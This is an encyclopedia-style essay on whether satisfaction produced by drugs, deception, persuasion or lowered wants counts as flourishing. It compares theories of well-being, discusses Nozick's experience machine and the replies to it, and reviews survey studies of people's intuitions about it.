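# Whether manipulated or engineered satisfaction counts as flourishing

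## Satisfaction, happiness and well-being

Well-being, also called flourishing, is how well a life is going for the person who lives it. Satisfaction is that person's favourable feeling about the life, or favourable judgement of it. The two often go together, so governments and social scientists ask people how satisfied they are to learn how a population is doing. But satisfaction can rise while the rest of a life stays the same. A drug can lift a person's mood, a lie can hide a failing marriage, and a persuasive speaker can talk people out of wanting what they lack. Philosophers disagree about whether satisfaction from such sources makes a life go better. The disagreement matters in practice because doctors, advertisers, governments and now the makers of AI systems can change how people feel about their lives.

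### Feeling good, judging one's life favourably, and doing well

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two senses in which philosophers use the word "happiness": a state of mind, and a life that goes well for the person living it. Calling a life happy in the second sense is a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact about Genghis Khan and still disagree about whether he had a happy life. One might think that what matters is getting what you want, while the other thinks a life of cruelty is a poor one, however successful. Most researchers who study happiness mean the state of mind, according to Happiness and Well-Being's *Lexicon*, an online glossary of the field.

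Happiness as a state of mind has two parts, feeling and judgement, which can differ. An artist may suffer most days and still wholeheartedly affirm her life, because comfort was never a high priority for her. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), the philosopher Sumner recalled how much his legs hurt after his first marathon, and said he would have felt cheated without the pain because it reminded him of what he had done. Survey data also show a difference between feeling and judgement. In a worldwide Gallup sample from 2010, household income correlated at 0.44 with people's ratings of their lives but at only 0.17 with pleasant feeling.

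Judging one's life satisfactory also involves deciding what counts as "good enough", and people with the same values can reasonably set that threshold differently. The residents of one country might report high satisfaction only because they would accept anything short of agony, while those of another, who have more of what they care about, report less. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis than before it, because he has come to prize gratitude and fortitude, yet believe that he is worse off. These judgments are consistent because whether he is satisfied with his life and whether he is better off are different questions.

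People readily infer from "he is happy" that "he is doing well", and the inference usually holds, but it can fail. If we learned that Ned, who is happy, has a wife and friends who secretly hate him, most of us would still think he had been happy but no longer think his life had been going well.

### Three theories, and what each makes of a survey answer

Theories of well-being try to identify what is good for a person in itself, rather than merely useful. Wealth is the standard example of something merely useful, as in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Most philosophers follow Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) in sorting the theories into three families, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

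Mental-state theories hold that only conscious experience makes a life better or worse for the person living it. Hedonism, the best known of them, counts only pleasure and pain. For a hedonist, an insincere compliment that you never see through does you as much good as a sincere one that feels just as good. Some versions of hedonism rank experiences by preference instead of ordinary pleasantness. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric and confused. Parfit's "preference-hedonism" implies that thinking in torment was better for Freud because he preferred it.

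Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman who wants to write a great novel. She does better if she writes one, but hallucinating that she has written it leaves her desire unfulfilled. Parfit limits the theory to desires about one's own life and calls the result the Success Theory. On this theory, facts that a person never learns can still affect how well their life goes. Parfit imagines an exiled parent whose children come to grief because of mistakes he made in raising them. The parent wanted above all to raise his children well, so the Success Theory implies that his failure makes his life worse even though he never learns of it.

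Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A contented man who spends his days on the sofa has what he wants and likes it, but an objective-list theorist can still deny that he is doing well. Parfit's sample list also includes bad things, such as deception and manipulation. A desire theorist can agree that deception is bad for people, but thinks this is because they do not want it, whereas an objective-list theorist thinks its badness explains why they do not want it.

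Theories of well-being differ on what a person's answer to a satisfaction survey is evidence of. A hedonist treats it as evidence of how the person feels. It is often decent evidence, and any pleasure the person takes in being satisfied itself counts toward well-being, but the suffering artist's answer would be misleading. A desire theorist treats the answer as evidence that the person believes he has what he wants, and so discounts it when that belief is false. For an objective-list theorist, the answer is less direct evidence, useful only to the extent that people with friends and knowledge tend to be satisfied.

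Another view, popular among social scientists but little discussed by philosophers, comes closest to equating well-being with satisfaction. It holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they judge it favourably as a whole. The working paper *Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues that this is a desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole. If so, relying on people's own judgements does not avoid the problems that false beliefs and altered desires pose for desire theories.

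People can also come to mistake satisfaction scores for well-being itself. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, describe how this happened with preferences. Economists once thought that happiness was what mattered but that it was impossible to measure, so they tracked preferences, which people reveal in their choices. Over the twentieth century, many economists and philosophers forgot the reason for this substitution and came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as well-being.

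Parfit ends by suggesting that what is good for a person may be to have knowledge, love and worthwhile activity while strongly wanting them, and that either half alone has little or no value. On this view satisfaction is necessary but not enough, so a town full of admirable but joyless people would also be doing badly.

### Raising satisfaction without improving conditions

At least four routes lead to higher satisfaction while a person's circumstances stay the same:

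- **False belief.** A man thinks his colleagues admire him, and they do not.
- **Drugs or direct stimulation of the brain.** These produce the feeling without the events that normally cause it.
- **Conditioning and persuasion.** These change how people react to their circumstances, or how they judge them.
- **Lowered wants.** People compare what they have with a shorter list.

The routes to engineered satisfaction overlap, since persuasion may work by planting a false belief or by reducing what a person wants. None of them requires someone else to manipulate the person, because people also deceive themselves, take drugs by choice and give up ambitions on their own after long thought.

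If someone else brings the change about, it may be manipulation. A workable definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning rather than engaging it. Philosophers dispute this definition and all its rivals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why "bypassing" is hard to define. If it means that reasoning plays no part, then hypnosis and conditioning qualify, at least as popular accounts portray them (almost certainly exaggerating their power), but nagging and guilt trips do not. If it means any influence other than rational argument, then a candidate who dresses up for a job interview is manipulating the panel. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery that leads people into faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. Others stress pressure, as when a patient takes a medicine because the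 doctor will be upset otherwise. Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation, and that clear cases shade gradually into innocent ones. Writers on free will use the word for the more drastic reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states.

Manipulation can also benefit the person being manipulated. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Perhaps he should have found a better way, but she may still be better off. So knowing that someone's satisfaction results from manipulation is not enough to determine how well her life is going.

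### Four towns with the same score

In each of four hypothetical towns, residents sincerely rate their life satisfaction at 9 out of 10 on average, higher than some years ago.

In Town A, people found better work and made closer friends. In Town B, people take a drug. In Town C, people wrongly believe that their families and neighbours like and respect them. In Town D, persuasion made people want less, and their work and friendships have not changed.

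We cannot tell the towns apart by their scores. Survey researchers can often live with unreliable individual answers, much as a large set of cheap thermometers will still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. But the comparison fails when something pushes one group's answers in a particular direction, as has happened in three of these towns. What a theory of well-being can add depends on which other facts it treats as relevant.

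| | Can hedonism tell it from Town A? | Can desire theory? | Can an objective-list theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Town B** (drug) | Only if life there feels different | Yes, if residents still want things that the drug does not supply | Yes, if good work and friendship are on the list |
| **Town C** (false beliefs) | Only if life there feels different | Yes, if residents want real regard | Yes, if real friendship is on the list, or deception is among the bads |
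| **Town D** (lowered wants) | Only if life there feels different | Depends on how the theory treats abandoned wants | Yes, if residents lack goods that are on the list |

Hedonists need more than a satisfaction score of 9, because it records a judgement rather than feelings. If the people of Town D endorse their lives but find their days no more pleasant than before, hedonists would rank them below a cheerful Town A. If experience in all four towns is equally pleasant, hedonists would rank them as equal for as long as that lasts. They can still worry that drugs will wear off or secrets will come out, but only because of the pain that would follow. Critics usually object to this ranking by citing Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give a person any experience they liked.

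For desire theorists, whether the drug in Town B benefits people depends on how it affects their desires. If it lifts their mood but they still want better jobs, that desire remains unfulfilled. A drug that creates a craving for itself is harder to assess. Parfit imagines an injection that gives you no pleasure but makes you overwhelmingly desire another dose each morning, which is always available. A theory that simply adds up fulfilled desires implies that this addiction benefits you, which he finds implausible. He prefers to count only global desires, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole, and you would presumably have a global desire not to be an addict.

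The theories disagree most sharply about Town C. Sumner observed that people who discover such a deception react with hurt and anger, and he took this as evidence that they had cared about how things were as well as how they seemed. Yet in the same article he held that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience, directly or indirectly. He tried to reconcile these claims by drawing on John Stuart Mill, whom he read as treating a pleasure as a whole made up of an activity and the enjoyment of it. If we extend that idea to affection, the people of Town C lack the enjoyment of being liked, because nobody likes them. Sumner later held that satisfaction counts only if it is informed and autonomous.

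Ordinary judgements do not clearly favour either side. Bronsteen and colleagues report experiments in which Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron described a cheerful, satisfied man who does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants' ratings depended mostly on the man's state of mind, but the hidden facts mattered more when participants were asked whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" than when they were asked whether he was happy. In their own first study, Bronsteen and colleagues described a painter named Richard, varied his happiness, his wish to be a painter and his success one at a time, and asked how well his life went for him. All three affected the answers, happiness especially strongly. This gives some support to hedonism as a large part of the everyday idea of well-being, but it bears only loosely on Town C, because the objective good in the painter's story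 was professional success and nobody was deceiving him.

Town D is the hardest case for desire theory. Suppose a resident has ten equally strong desires about his own life, and four are fulfilled. A summing version of the theory would add 1 for each fulfilled desire and subtract 1 for each unfulfilled one, so he scores 4 − 6 = −2. If his circumstances improve until nine desires are fulfilled, he scores 9 − 1 = 8. If someone instead persuades him to drop the six he cannot fulfil, he scores 4 − 0 = 4. Persuasion raises his score by 6 points, and better circumstances raise it by 10. But a theory that looked at the share of desires fulfilled would rank persuasion first, because it leaves him with 100 per cent of his desires fulfilled, compared with 90 per cent under better circumstances.

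Counting only global desires does not clearly help, because the resident may have preferred an ambitious life before the persuasion and a modest one after it. Parfit discusses a milder conflict, in which someone chooses between a party and an evening with *King Lear* and would regret neither. He suggests comparing how glad the person would be in each case. That seems sensible for an evening out, but in Town D the persuader may have influenced how glad people are as well as what they want, in which case the comparison relies on the attitudes in dispute.

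## Nozick's experience machine and the replies to it

The experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974 and again in 1989, is the best-known objection to judging Town C as good as an equally pleasant Town A. For decades philosophers treated it as a decisive argument against hedonism and every other mental-state theory. Specialists have become much less confident since about 2010, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, though philosophers who do not work on the topic often still hold the older view.

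### Nozick's two versions

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or getting to know a new friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose about two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then spend ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank choosing the next programme. While inside, you would not know that you were in the tank. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay out to look after them. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and he expected you to refuse.

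Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, we want to do certain things, such as write a novel, and often we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines us to a world that people have made, and many of us want to stay open to contact with something deeper. He thought this explained why people argue fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way of reaching a deeper reality.

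Nozick then imagined other machines to try to supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you want to be, provided you remained yourself. If the experience machine left out only a good character, you could use the transformation machine first and then plug in, but Nozick thought that surely nobody would. A result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced, satisfying the wish to make a difference. He was most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us, and he suggested that we want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality. The refusal becomes less obvious, though, as the machines improve. If the transformation machine has made someone kind and the result machine delivers his medical discoveries to real patients, he is missing only his own part in the work.

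The 1989 version, in *The Examined Life*, removes several distractions. You can enter for the rest of your life, with no breaks to choose experiences. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines to everyone, and a random device can add uncertainty for those who like it. Nozick also made clear that his question was about value. He asked whether life on the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. He had no objection to short spells on the machine, which might teach people something or give them harmless pleasure.

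Nozick also considered a machine that gives everyone a matching piece of the same illusion, so that nobody is alone in it. This seemed to him less objectionable, but still objectionable. On his view, therefore, a whole population could agree about the world it lived in and be satisfied with it, but still lack something important.

### From what people want to what is good for them

Many readers take Nozick to be arguing from what people want. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, set out that argument in order to attack it:

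1. People care about things besides how their lives feel from the inside.
2. So how a life feels from the inside is not all that matters.
3. So happiness is not the only thing that is good for a person in itself.

The argument is invalid because it uses "matters" in two senses. In the inference from step 1 to step 2, the word means that people care about something, as when it matters to me whether it rains today, but in the inference from step 2 to step 3, it means that something affects how well a person's life goes. A hedonist can agree that people care about reality but deny that reality is good for them in itself.

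To repair the argument, a critic needs a premise that connects what people want with what is good for them. Silverstein considered several. One is that whatever nearly everyone wants is good for people in itself, but nearly everyone wants wealth, and some people live well without it. A narrower premise counts only what nearly everyone wants for its own sake. To test it, Silverstein imagined tobacco companies that add a powerfully addictive chemical to cigarettes, until most of the world wants to smoke and wants nothing else. Smoking gives these people no pleasure, and they refuse a cure. The premise implies that smoking is the only good thing in their lives, which is hard to believe. The case resembles Parfit's addictive injection, but Silverstein used it to show that even a universal desire is fallible evidence of what is good for us.

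The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation, because fallible evidence is still evidence. On this reading, most people value contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that such contact is good for them. Hedonists can answer by finding a better explanation. One candidate is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is presented as one's present state. Researchers have tested this explanation with surveys.

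Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, offered a reconstruction that does not mention anyone's wants:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. Hedonism implies that plugging in would be best for a person.
3. So hedonism is false.

This argument is valid, and its success depends almost entirely on the first premise. Bramble thinks Nozick never argued for that premise and expected readers to find it obvious. On this reading, Nozick's only purpose in asking whether you would plug in was to prompt a judgement about whether doing so would be good for you.

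The reading also helps answer Baber's objection, in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* (2008), that the thought experiment assumes a desire theory and so cannot support any theory of well-being, including that one. Her objection works against anyone who reasons directly from what people would choose, but Nozick denied in 1989 that he was reasoning this way. He held that we desire contact with reality because it is important, and that it would be important even if we did not desire it.

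Asking people whether they would enter the machine is a poor test of what well-being is. In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) reported that she would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves. She is not a hedonist, but she admitted that she would want to know this even if knowing were bad for her. To treat a refusal as evidence about well-being, we would first have to separate self-interested reasons from other reasons, which we cannot do without already having a theory of well-being.

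Hawkins also corrected a common misunderstanding about what critics of hedonism have to show. Her students often protest that an orphan in a slum, with little hope of anything better, might be wise to plug in. A critic of hedonism can agree, and can rank life on the machine above many real lives. Hedonism implies that a perfect machine offers the best life there is, so the critic needs to show only that some other life is better.

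### Two lives that feel the same

Roger Crisp proposed a version in which nobody chooses whether to use the machine, and Hawkins retells it as a story about twins. Molly lives happily in the real world until she is 100. Scientists take her sister Polly away at birth and attach her to an experience machine, where she has, moment for moment, the same experiences as Molly. Polly also dies at 100, just as content. The question is whether one twin had a better life than the other. Because neither twin faces a choice, fear of faulty equipment and attachment to one's present life are much less likely to distort the reader's answer.

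*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) presents a similar argument by Eden Lin. Two people, A and B, have lives that feel identical, but B's takes place in a machine. Nobody cares about B or depends on him. Lin argues that hedonism is false because A is better off than B, and A would not be better off if hedonism were true.

The same comparison works without a machine. Shelly Kagan described a successful businessman whose family loves him and whose colleagues and community respect him, and then a second life that feels exactly the same but in which all these people are deceiving him for their own gain. Nozick's 1989 text describes a similar case, an artist whose critics and friends praise his work but snicker behind his back, whose partner is unfaithful, and whose children detest him. Nozick wrote that few of us would wish such a life on our own children, however pleasant it felt.

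Bramble, however, thinks these comparisons make a weaker case than the original, because he finds it much easier to believe that two lives with identical experiences are equally good than that someone halfway through life would do best to plug in.

The businessman's case applies to Town C with a complication, because the deceivers there are residents too. If everyone in Town C is wrong to think that their family and neighbours like them, then nobody there likes their own family or neighbours. They therefore lack the pleasant experience of being fond of other people, which the people of Town A have. A hedonist could rank Town C below Town A based on their residents' feelings alone.

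A clean test has to compare individuals. Suppose a woman in Town A has friends who are fond of her. Her double in Town C spends the same evenings laughing at the same jokes and feels just as warmly towards her companions, but they secretly cannot stand her. Hedonism implies that the two women are doing equally well. The same test for a whole society would need deceivers from outside it, as in Nozick's shared illusion or a town where hired actors play everybody's friends.

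Suppose we judge that the deceived woman is worse off. Hawkins points out that a judgement of this kind leaves open what is missing. It could be the affection itself, or it could be knowledge of where she stands. The two can come apart, as they do in four versions of the woman's life that follow Hawkins's scheme:

| Her friends like her | She knows how they feel | If only getting what she wants counts | If only knowledge counts |
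|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Better | Better |
| Yes | No | Better | Worse |
| No | Yes | Worse | Better |
| No | No | Worse | Worse |

The difference affects whether we should tell her. She is better off hearing the truth if only knowledge counts, but not if all that counts is her wish for real affection, which would stay unfulfilled. The truth would also hurt her. Many theories give weight to knowledge, to that wish and to happiness, so they would have to balance the gain in knowledge against the pain.

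### Can hedonists explain the judgement away?

Hedonists often concede that Polly's life and the businessman's seem worse than their counterparts, but argue that this impression comes from something other than how well the lives go.

Silverstein traced our aversion to the machine to the way we acquire desires. Following Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he argued that we come to want whatever has made us happy, and in time want it for its own sake. A person who took up philosophy for enjoyment may carry on for a while after the enjoyment stops. People who pursue only their own happiness tend to miss it, as Henry Sidgwick observed, so experience weakens that desire and strengthens others. Because deception nearly always ends in suffering, we also come to want the truth, and this desire makes us recoil even from a machine in which deception would never hurt us. Silverstein further concluded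 that if all our desires trace back to happiness, the most plausible explanation is that only happiness is good for us in itself.

Silverstein accepts that people want things other than pleasure for their own sake, and claims only that pleasure gave rise to those wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people's refusal to plug in suggests they are not motivated by pleasure alone, but his argument does not require them to be.

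Bramble's questions are harder to answer. He asks how a person's own desire for contact with reality leads them to judge that such contact is good for other people. He finds Nozick's premise highly intuitive, yet doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. He also asks which judgements about well-being would survive this kind of suspicion, since hedonists need to keep at least the judgement that pleasure is good. Silverstein's further conclusion is weaker still, because the same history fits a rival view. Pleasure might have trained us to want truth and friendship because they are good for us, much as sweetness leads animals to ripe fruit.

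Crisp, a hedonist even though he devised the comparison of identical lives, offered an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to fool, and those who valued accomplishment for its own sake became better hunters, which earned them food and status. Bramble's question about surviving judgements also applies to his account, since evolution presumably gave us our liking for pleasure too.

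Silverstein also argued that our desires and judgements developed in ordinary life, so we should not trust them about a situation as strange as the tank. This argument weakens the machine example somewhat and the businessman example less, because false friends and unfaithful spouses are part of ordinary life. But ordinary life never guarantees that a lie will stay hidden, so it is hard to be sure that people who pity the businessman have set aside the risk that he will find out.

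Sharon Hewitt has more general doubts about thought experiments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that they draw out judgements we make before we reflect. We cannot see where these judgements come from, and reflection may not reveal it, so we should not treat them as direct evidence of what is valuable in itself. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a single case, but hedonism also relies on intuition. Silverstein defends it partly by appealing to what he calls our most central intuition about well-being, that if anything is good for a person, happiness is. If we rejected every judgement whose source we could not see, we would lose the main support for hedonism as well as the main objection to it.

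Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement influences our reactions to the machine. Since a real life does some good in the world and a life in the machine does none, we may notice that the real life is morally better and mistake this for its being better for the person who lives it. Silverstein made the same point about other kinds of value. Life in a tank is ugly and develops few of the capacities central to human nature, but it might still be going well for the person in the tank. James Griffin had claimed in 1986 that he preferred reality because it would make his life better for him, and not for any moral or aesthetic reason. Silverstein doubts that anyone can separate these reasons so confidently by introspection.

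We can test the moral explanation by changing the cases. Lin's stipulation that nobody depends on B removes part of the moral difference, though B still does nothing for strangers. The businessman can serve his customers equally well in both of his lives, so his contribution to the world cannot explain why one seems worse. But his family and colleagues are wronging him, and disgust at their behaviour may affect how we judge his life. We can instead imagine that nobody lies to him, but he mistakes his colleagues' mere politeness for admiration and nobody ever discovers the mistake. If he still seems to be missing something, disapproval is not the reason.

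### Reality as a free extra

The comparison of identical lives has a weakness that Nozick's original does not. Both lives contain the same pleasures, so someone who chooses the real one gives up no pleasure. Nobody can reasonably be completely certain that hedonism is true, and anyone with the slightest doubt has a reason to choose the real life. This is the "freebie problem" in the title of Weijers and Nicholls's paper.

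Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that hedonism is true, and that real life and life on the machine would each give her 100 units of pleasure. Suppose also that contact with reality is worth another 20 units if hedonism is false. The expected value of real life is then 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 102, against 100 for the machine, so she should choose real life despite being almost sure of hedonism. If the machine offered 150 units of pleasure, she should choose the machine, and refusing it would mean that she gave reality far more weight than we have assumed here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that in a useful thought experiment, choosing reality must mean giving up a lot of pleasure, as it did in Nozick's.

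The freebie problem is serious for researchers who ask people to choose between two lives that feel identical. It is less serious for Lin's argument, which starts from a claim about which person is better off. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of hedonism should say that A and B are probably equally well off. If she is instead convinced that A is better off, the free extra cannot explain her conviction.

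### Hedonism without the machine

Some hedonists accept that plugging in would not be best for a person but deny that hedonism implies otherwise. One suggestion, based on Nozick's remark about suicide, is that you might not survive plugging in, because the machine must tamper with your memory to make you forget that you chose the tank. But if somebody plugged you in while you slept, there would be no choice to erase, and this would still not seem best for you. Another suggestion is that a machine could never fully imitate the subtle speech and gestures of a friend, so the pleasures of friendship would be missing. But the thought experiment stipulates a perfect simulation. Even if it didn't, Bramble notes, the reply would work only if the missing pleasures were so valuable that nothing else the machine offered could make up for them.

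Fred Feldman changed the theory instead. According to his truth-adjusted hedonism, a pleasure adds more to a person's well-being when the person takes it in something true. This deals with Town C, where people's enjoyment of being liked would count for less because nobody likes them. But it is no longer a mental-state theory, because two people could have exactly the same experiences and one could still be better off because of facts that neither could detect.

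### Whether desire theories escape

Desire theories seem to pass Nozick's test easily. Polly wants to visit Japan, but the machine only gives her experiences of Japan. Her desire remains unfulfilled even though she never finds out, as do most of the important desires of her life. Many philosophers therefore took the machine as a reason to give up hedonism for a desire theory.

Whether a desire theory avoids the experience machine objection depends on what people want. Victor, a hypothetical man, cares only about how his life feels. He understands exactly what the machine does and is eager to plug in. Once inside, he has everything he wants, so a desire theory implies that his life is going as well as a life can, just as a mental-state theory does. A critic who rejected hedonism because life on the machine is not the best life, and adopted a desire theory instead, has to accept that it is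 the best life for Victor.

*The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) concludes that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for desire theories too. Bramble agrees, and suggests that philosophers should treat the machine as an objection to both kinds of theory together. He thinks people like Victor seem to us to be making a mistake that goes beyond misunderstanding their own preferences. If Bramble is right, it does not obviously help to count only the desires Victor would have if well informed, because Victor already knows about the tank and the electrodes.

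Desire theorists can accept that Victor is doing well and hold that those who pity him are imagining how they would feel in his place. The pity may come from their own desire for contact with reality, as Silverstein supposed when he defended hedonism.

The case against desire theories seems weaker than the case against hedonism. Desire theorists and objective-list theorists can agree that Polly is missing something, because she wanted to see Japan. Victor, however, has everything he wants. Anyone who thinks he is missing out has to believe that some things are good for people who do not care about them at all, and many desire theorists reject that belief.

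Some residents of Town C may, like Victor, want only a convincing show of their neighbours' regard. A desire theory implies that the deception does not harm them. If someone used persuasion or a drug to give the other residents the same desire, the theory would imply that the deception did not harm them either, even though their neighbours liked them no more than before.

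## Surveys of what people say about the machine

Nozick expected his readers to refuse the machine, and for decades philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would. Since 2010 researchers have asked students, online workers and professional philosophers. Most people refuse the machine as Nozick described it, but changing the story can turn a large majority for reality into an even split or near unanimity. Hedonists and their critics disagree about whether people answer the changed versions differently because they are avoiding a mistake or because they are responding to a different offer.

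### Refusals, and the reasons people give

For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student answered one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred to live in reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later used a shorter version and found that 71 per cent preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

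Weijers also asked for reasons. By his count, 34 per cent of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the story, a failure known as imaginative resistance. Some doubted that the machine would work, for example, although the story guarantees that it does. He thought another 10 per cent had added details that are not in the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this second count unfair, because it includes students who found the machine scary or unnatural, and the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

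If we exclude the 34 per cent of refusals attributed to misreading (about 22 of 66), 44 refusals remain against 13 acceptances. A majority of 77 per cent still choose reality, assuming that everyone who accepted had followed the story. But the sheets may not reveal who followed it. Weijers acknowledges that some students may have had a gut reaction and made up a justification afterwards.

Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers follow the rules of a thought experiment better than other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or embellished the story, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople. The philosophers were also only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. This is a good reason not to give their answers extra weight, although sorting written explanations is a crude method. One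 philosopher objected that a girlfriend would be sad, which is not really a failure of imagination. The objection addresses what to do, whereas the researcher wanted to know what would be best for the person choosing, and Hawkins had warned that the two questions are hard to separate.

### Asking people who are already inside

Status quo bias could explain many refusals without any appeal to the value of reality. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes two studies of the bias outside philosophy. In one, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, then let them swap. Only about 10 per cent did. If the students had chosen the gift they liked better, about half would have swapped, however popular mugs were. In the other, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability.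 About 60 per cent of customers with expensive, reliable service preferred what they had, as did a similar share of those with cheap, unreliable service. Only 6 per cent of each group wanted what the other group had.

Weijers's explanation for why people refuse the machine is that they give a possible loss about twice the weight of an equal gain. Entering means losing a whole familiar life, so the offer may look bad even to someone who doesn't care about reality for its own sake.

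One way to check is to reverse the story, as Adam Kolber proposed in 1994. If people refuse to enter the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave it. Felipe De Brigard tried this on American undergraduates in a paper of 2010, and Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, quotes his story in full. A Mr Smith rings the doorbell on a Saturday morning and explains that someone has plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake. Everything you have experienced so far came from a computer program. You can stay connected, and forget this conversation, or go back to your real life. De Brigard varied what Mr Smith says about that real life:

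| What students learned about real life | Would go back to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| It is not at all like the life they have known (a follow-up study) | 41% |

The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the first three figures, and the fourth follows from Ross's report that 59 per cent would stay. The 13 per cent figure belongs only to the prison version, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as the overall result. Few people would leave a pleasant life for a prison cell, even if they valued reality a great deal. It is fairer to compare the 84 per cent who chose reality in Nozick's version with the 54 per cent who would go back without knowing what awaited them, which is a fall of about 30 points rather than 70.

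De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been experiencing, whether it is real or virtual. His best evidence is that Monaco attracted no more students than an unknown life did. But each of the first three versions went to only 24 students, so the 54 per cent who chose the unknown life and the 50 per cent who chose Monaco were 13 and 12 people. A sample this small could easily hide a real difference of 20 points. He also did not test Nozick's own version, so we have to compare his students with Weijers's. And attachment to the familiar cannot fully explain the results, since students were much more willing to leave for Monaco than for prison. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion as a second possible influence.

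The reversed story is relevant to Town C, where residents wrongly believe that their neighbours like them. If someone revealed the deception and offered to undo it, many residents might vote to keep things as they were simply because this was the life they knew, so their vote would be weak evidence that the deception was good for them.

### Choosing for a stranger

Reversing the story does not remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the familiar option. Weijers therefore wrote a version in which neither option is more familiar and the respondent's own life is not at stake. Boris, a stranger, has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for good, and he will not remember choosing. Students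 had to ignore the effects on everyone else, assume that the machine works perfectly, and pick the best option for Boris.

In the survey, 54.5 per cent of respondents chose the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reprints the story and gives the number of respondents as 82, but a note in Weijers's paper implies 77, which fits the percentage better (42 out of 77). With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the result is closer to an even split than to a clear preference for the machine.

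Support for the machine was nearly 40 points higher than in Nozick's version, but only part of the increase came from dividing Boris's past between reality and the machine. Weijers (2018) breaks the increase into three steps in a conference talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Removing distractions from Nozick's story added about 16 points, having people choose for a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past added 12. The last step is the cleanest measure of status quo bias, and its size is consistent with a modest bias. The middle step is harder to interpret, because people may judge more clearly when their own lives are not at stake, or they may just care less whether a stranger's friendships are real.

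In an earlier version, which Weijers ran in 2011, people in the machine really made autonomous decisions. Just over 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, people only felt as if they were making decisions, and support was about 6 percentage points lower. That gap could easily be chance, so we can't tell from it whether students cared about the difference.

### Losing reality or losing the people one knows

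Basil Smith explained De Brigard's results differently. Someone who leaves the machine for an unknown life loses every friend, relative and familiar place. Wanting to keep these is reasonable, unlike preferring a mug merely because someone has just handed it to you. Smith also surveyed a more varied group in two countries. When his story stressed that they would have to start again in reality, 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's follow-up.

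Weijers surveyed American online workers to test how much relationships matter in deciding whether to enter the machine. He offered 140 of them a place in a machine that would be vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, free of illness, and full of convincing copies of the people they liked. Forty-two per cent thought they should accept. Another 101 read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be contacted. Of these, 68 per cent thought they should accept.

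Weijers said the result showed that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The figures do not support such a precise claim, because they measure how many people chose reality, not how much anyone valued it. The addition may also have made the machine look safer, since everyone the respondents trusted had chosen it. Still, the 26-point increase is large and suggests that much of what people want from reality is the company of particular people.

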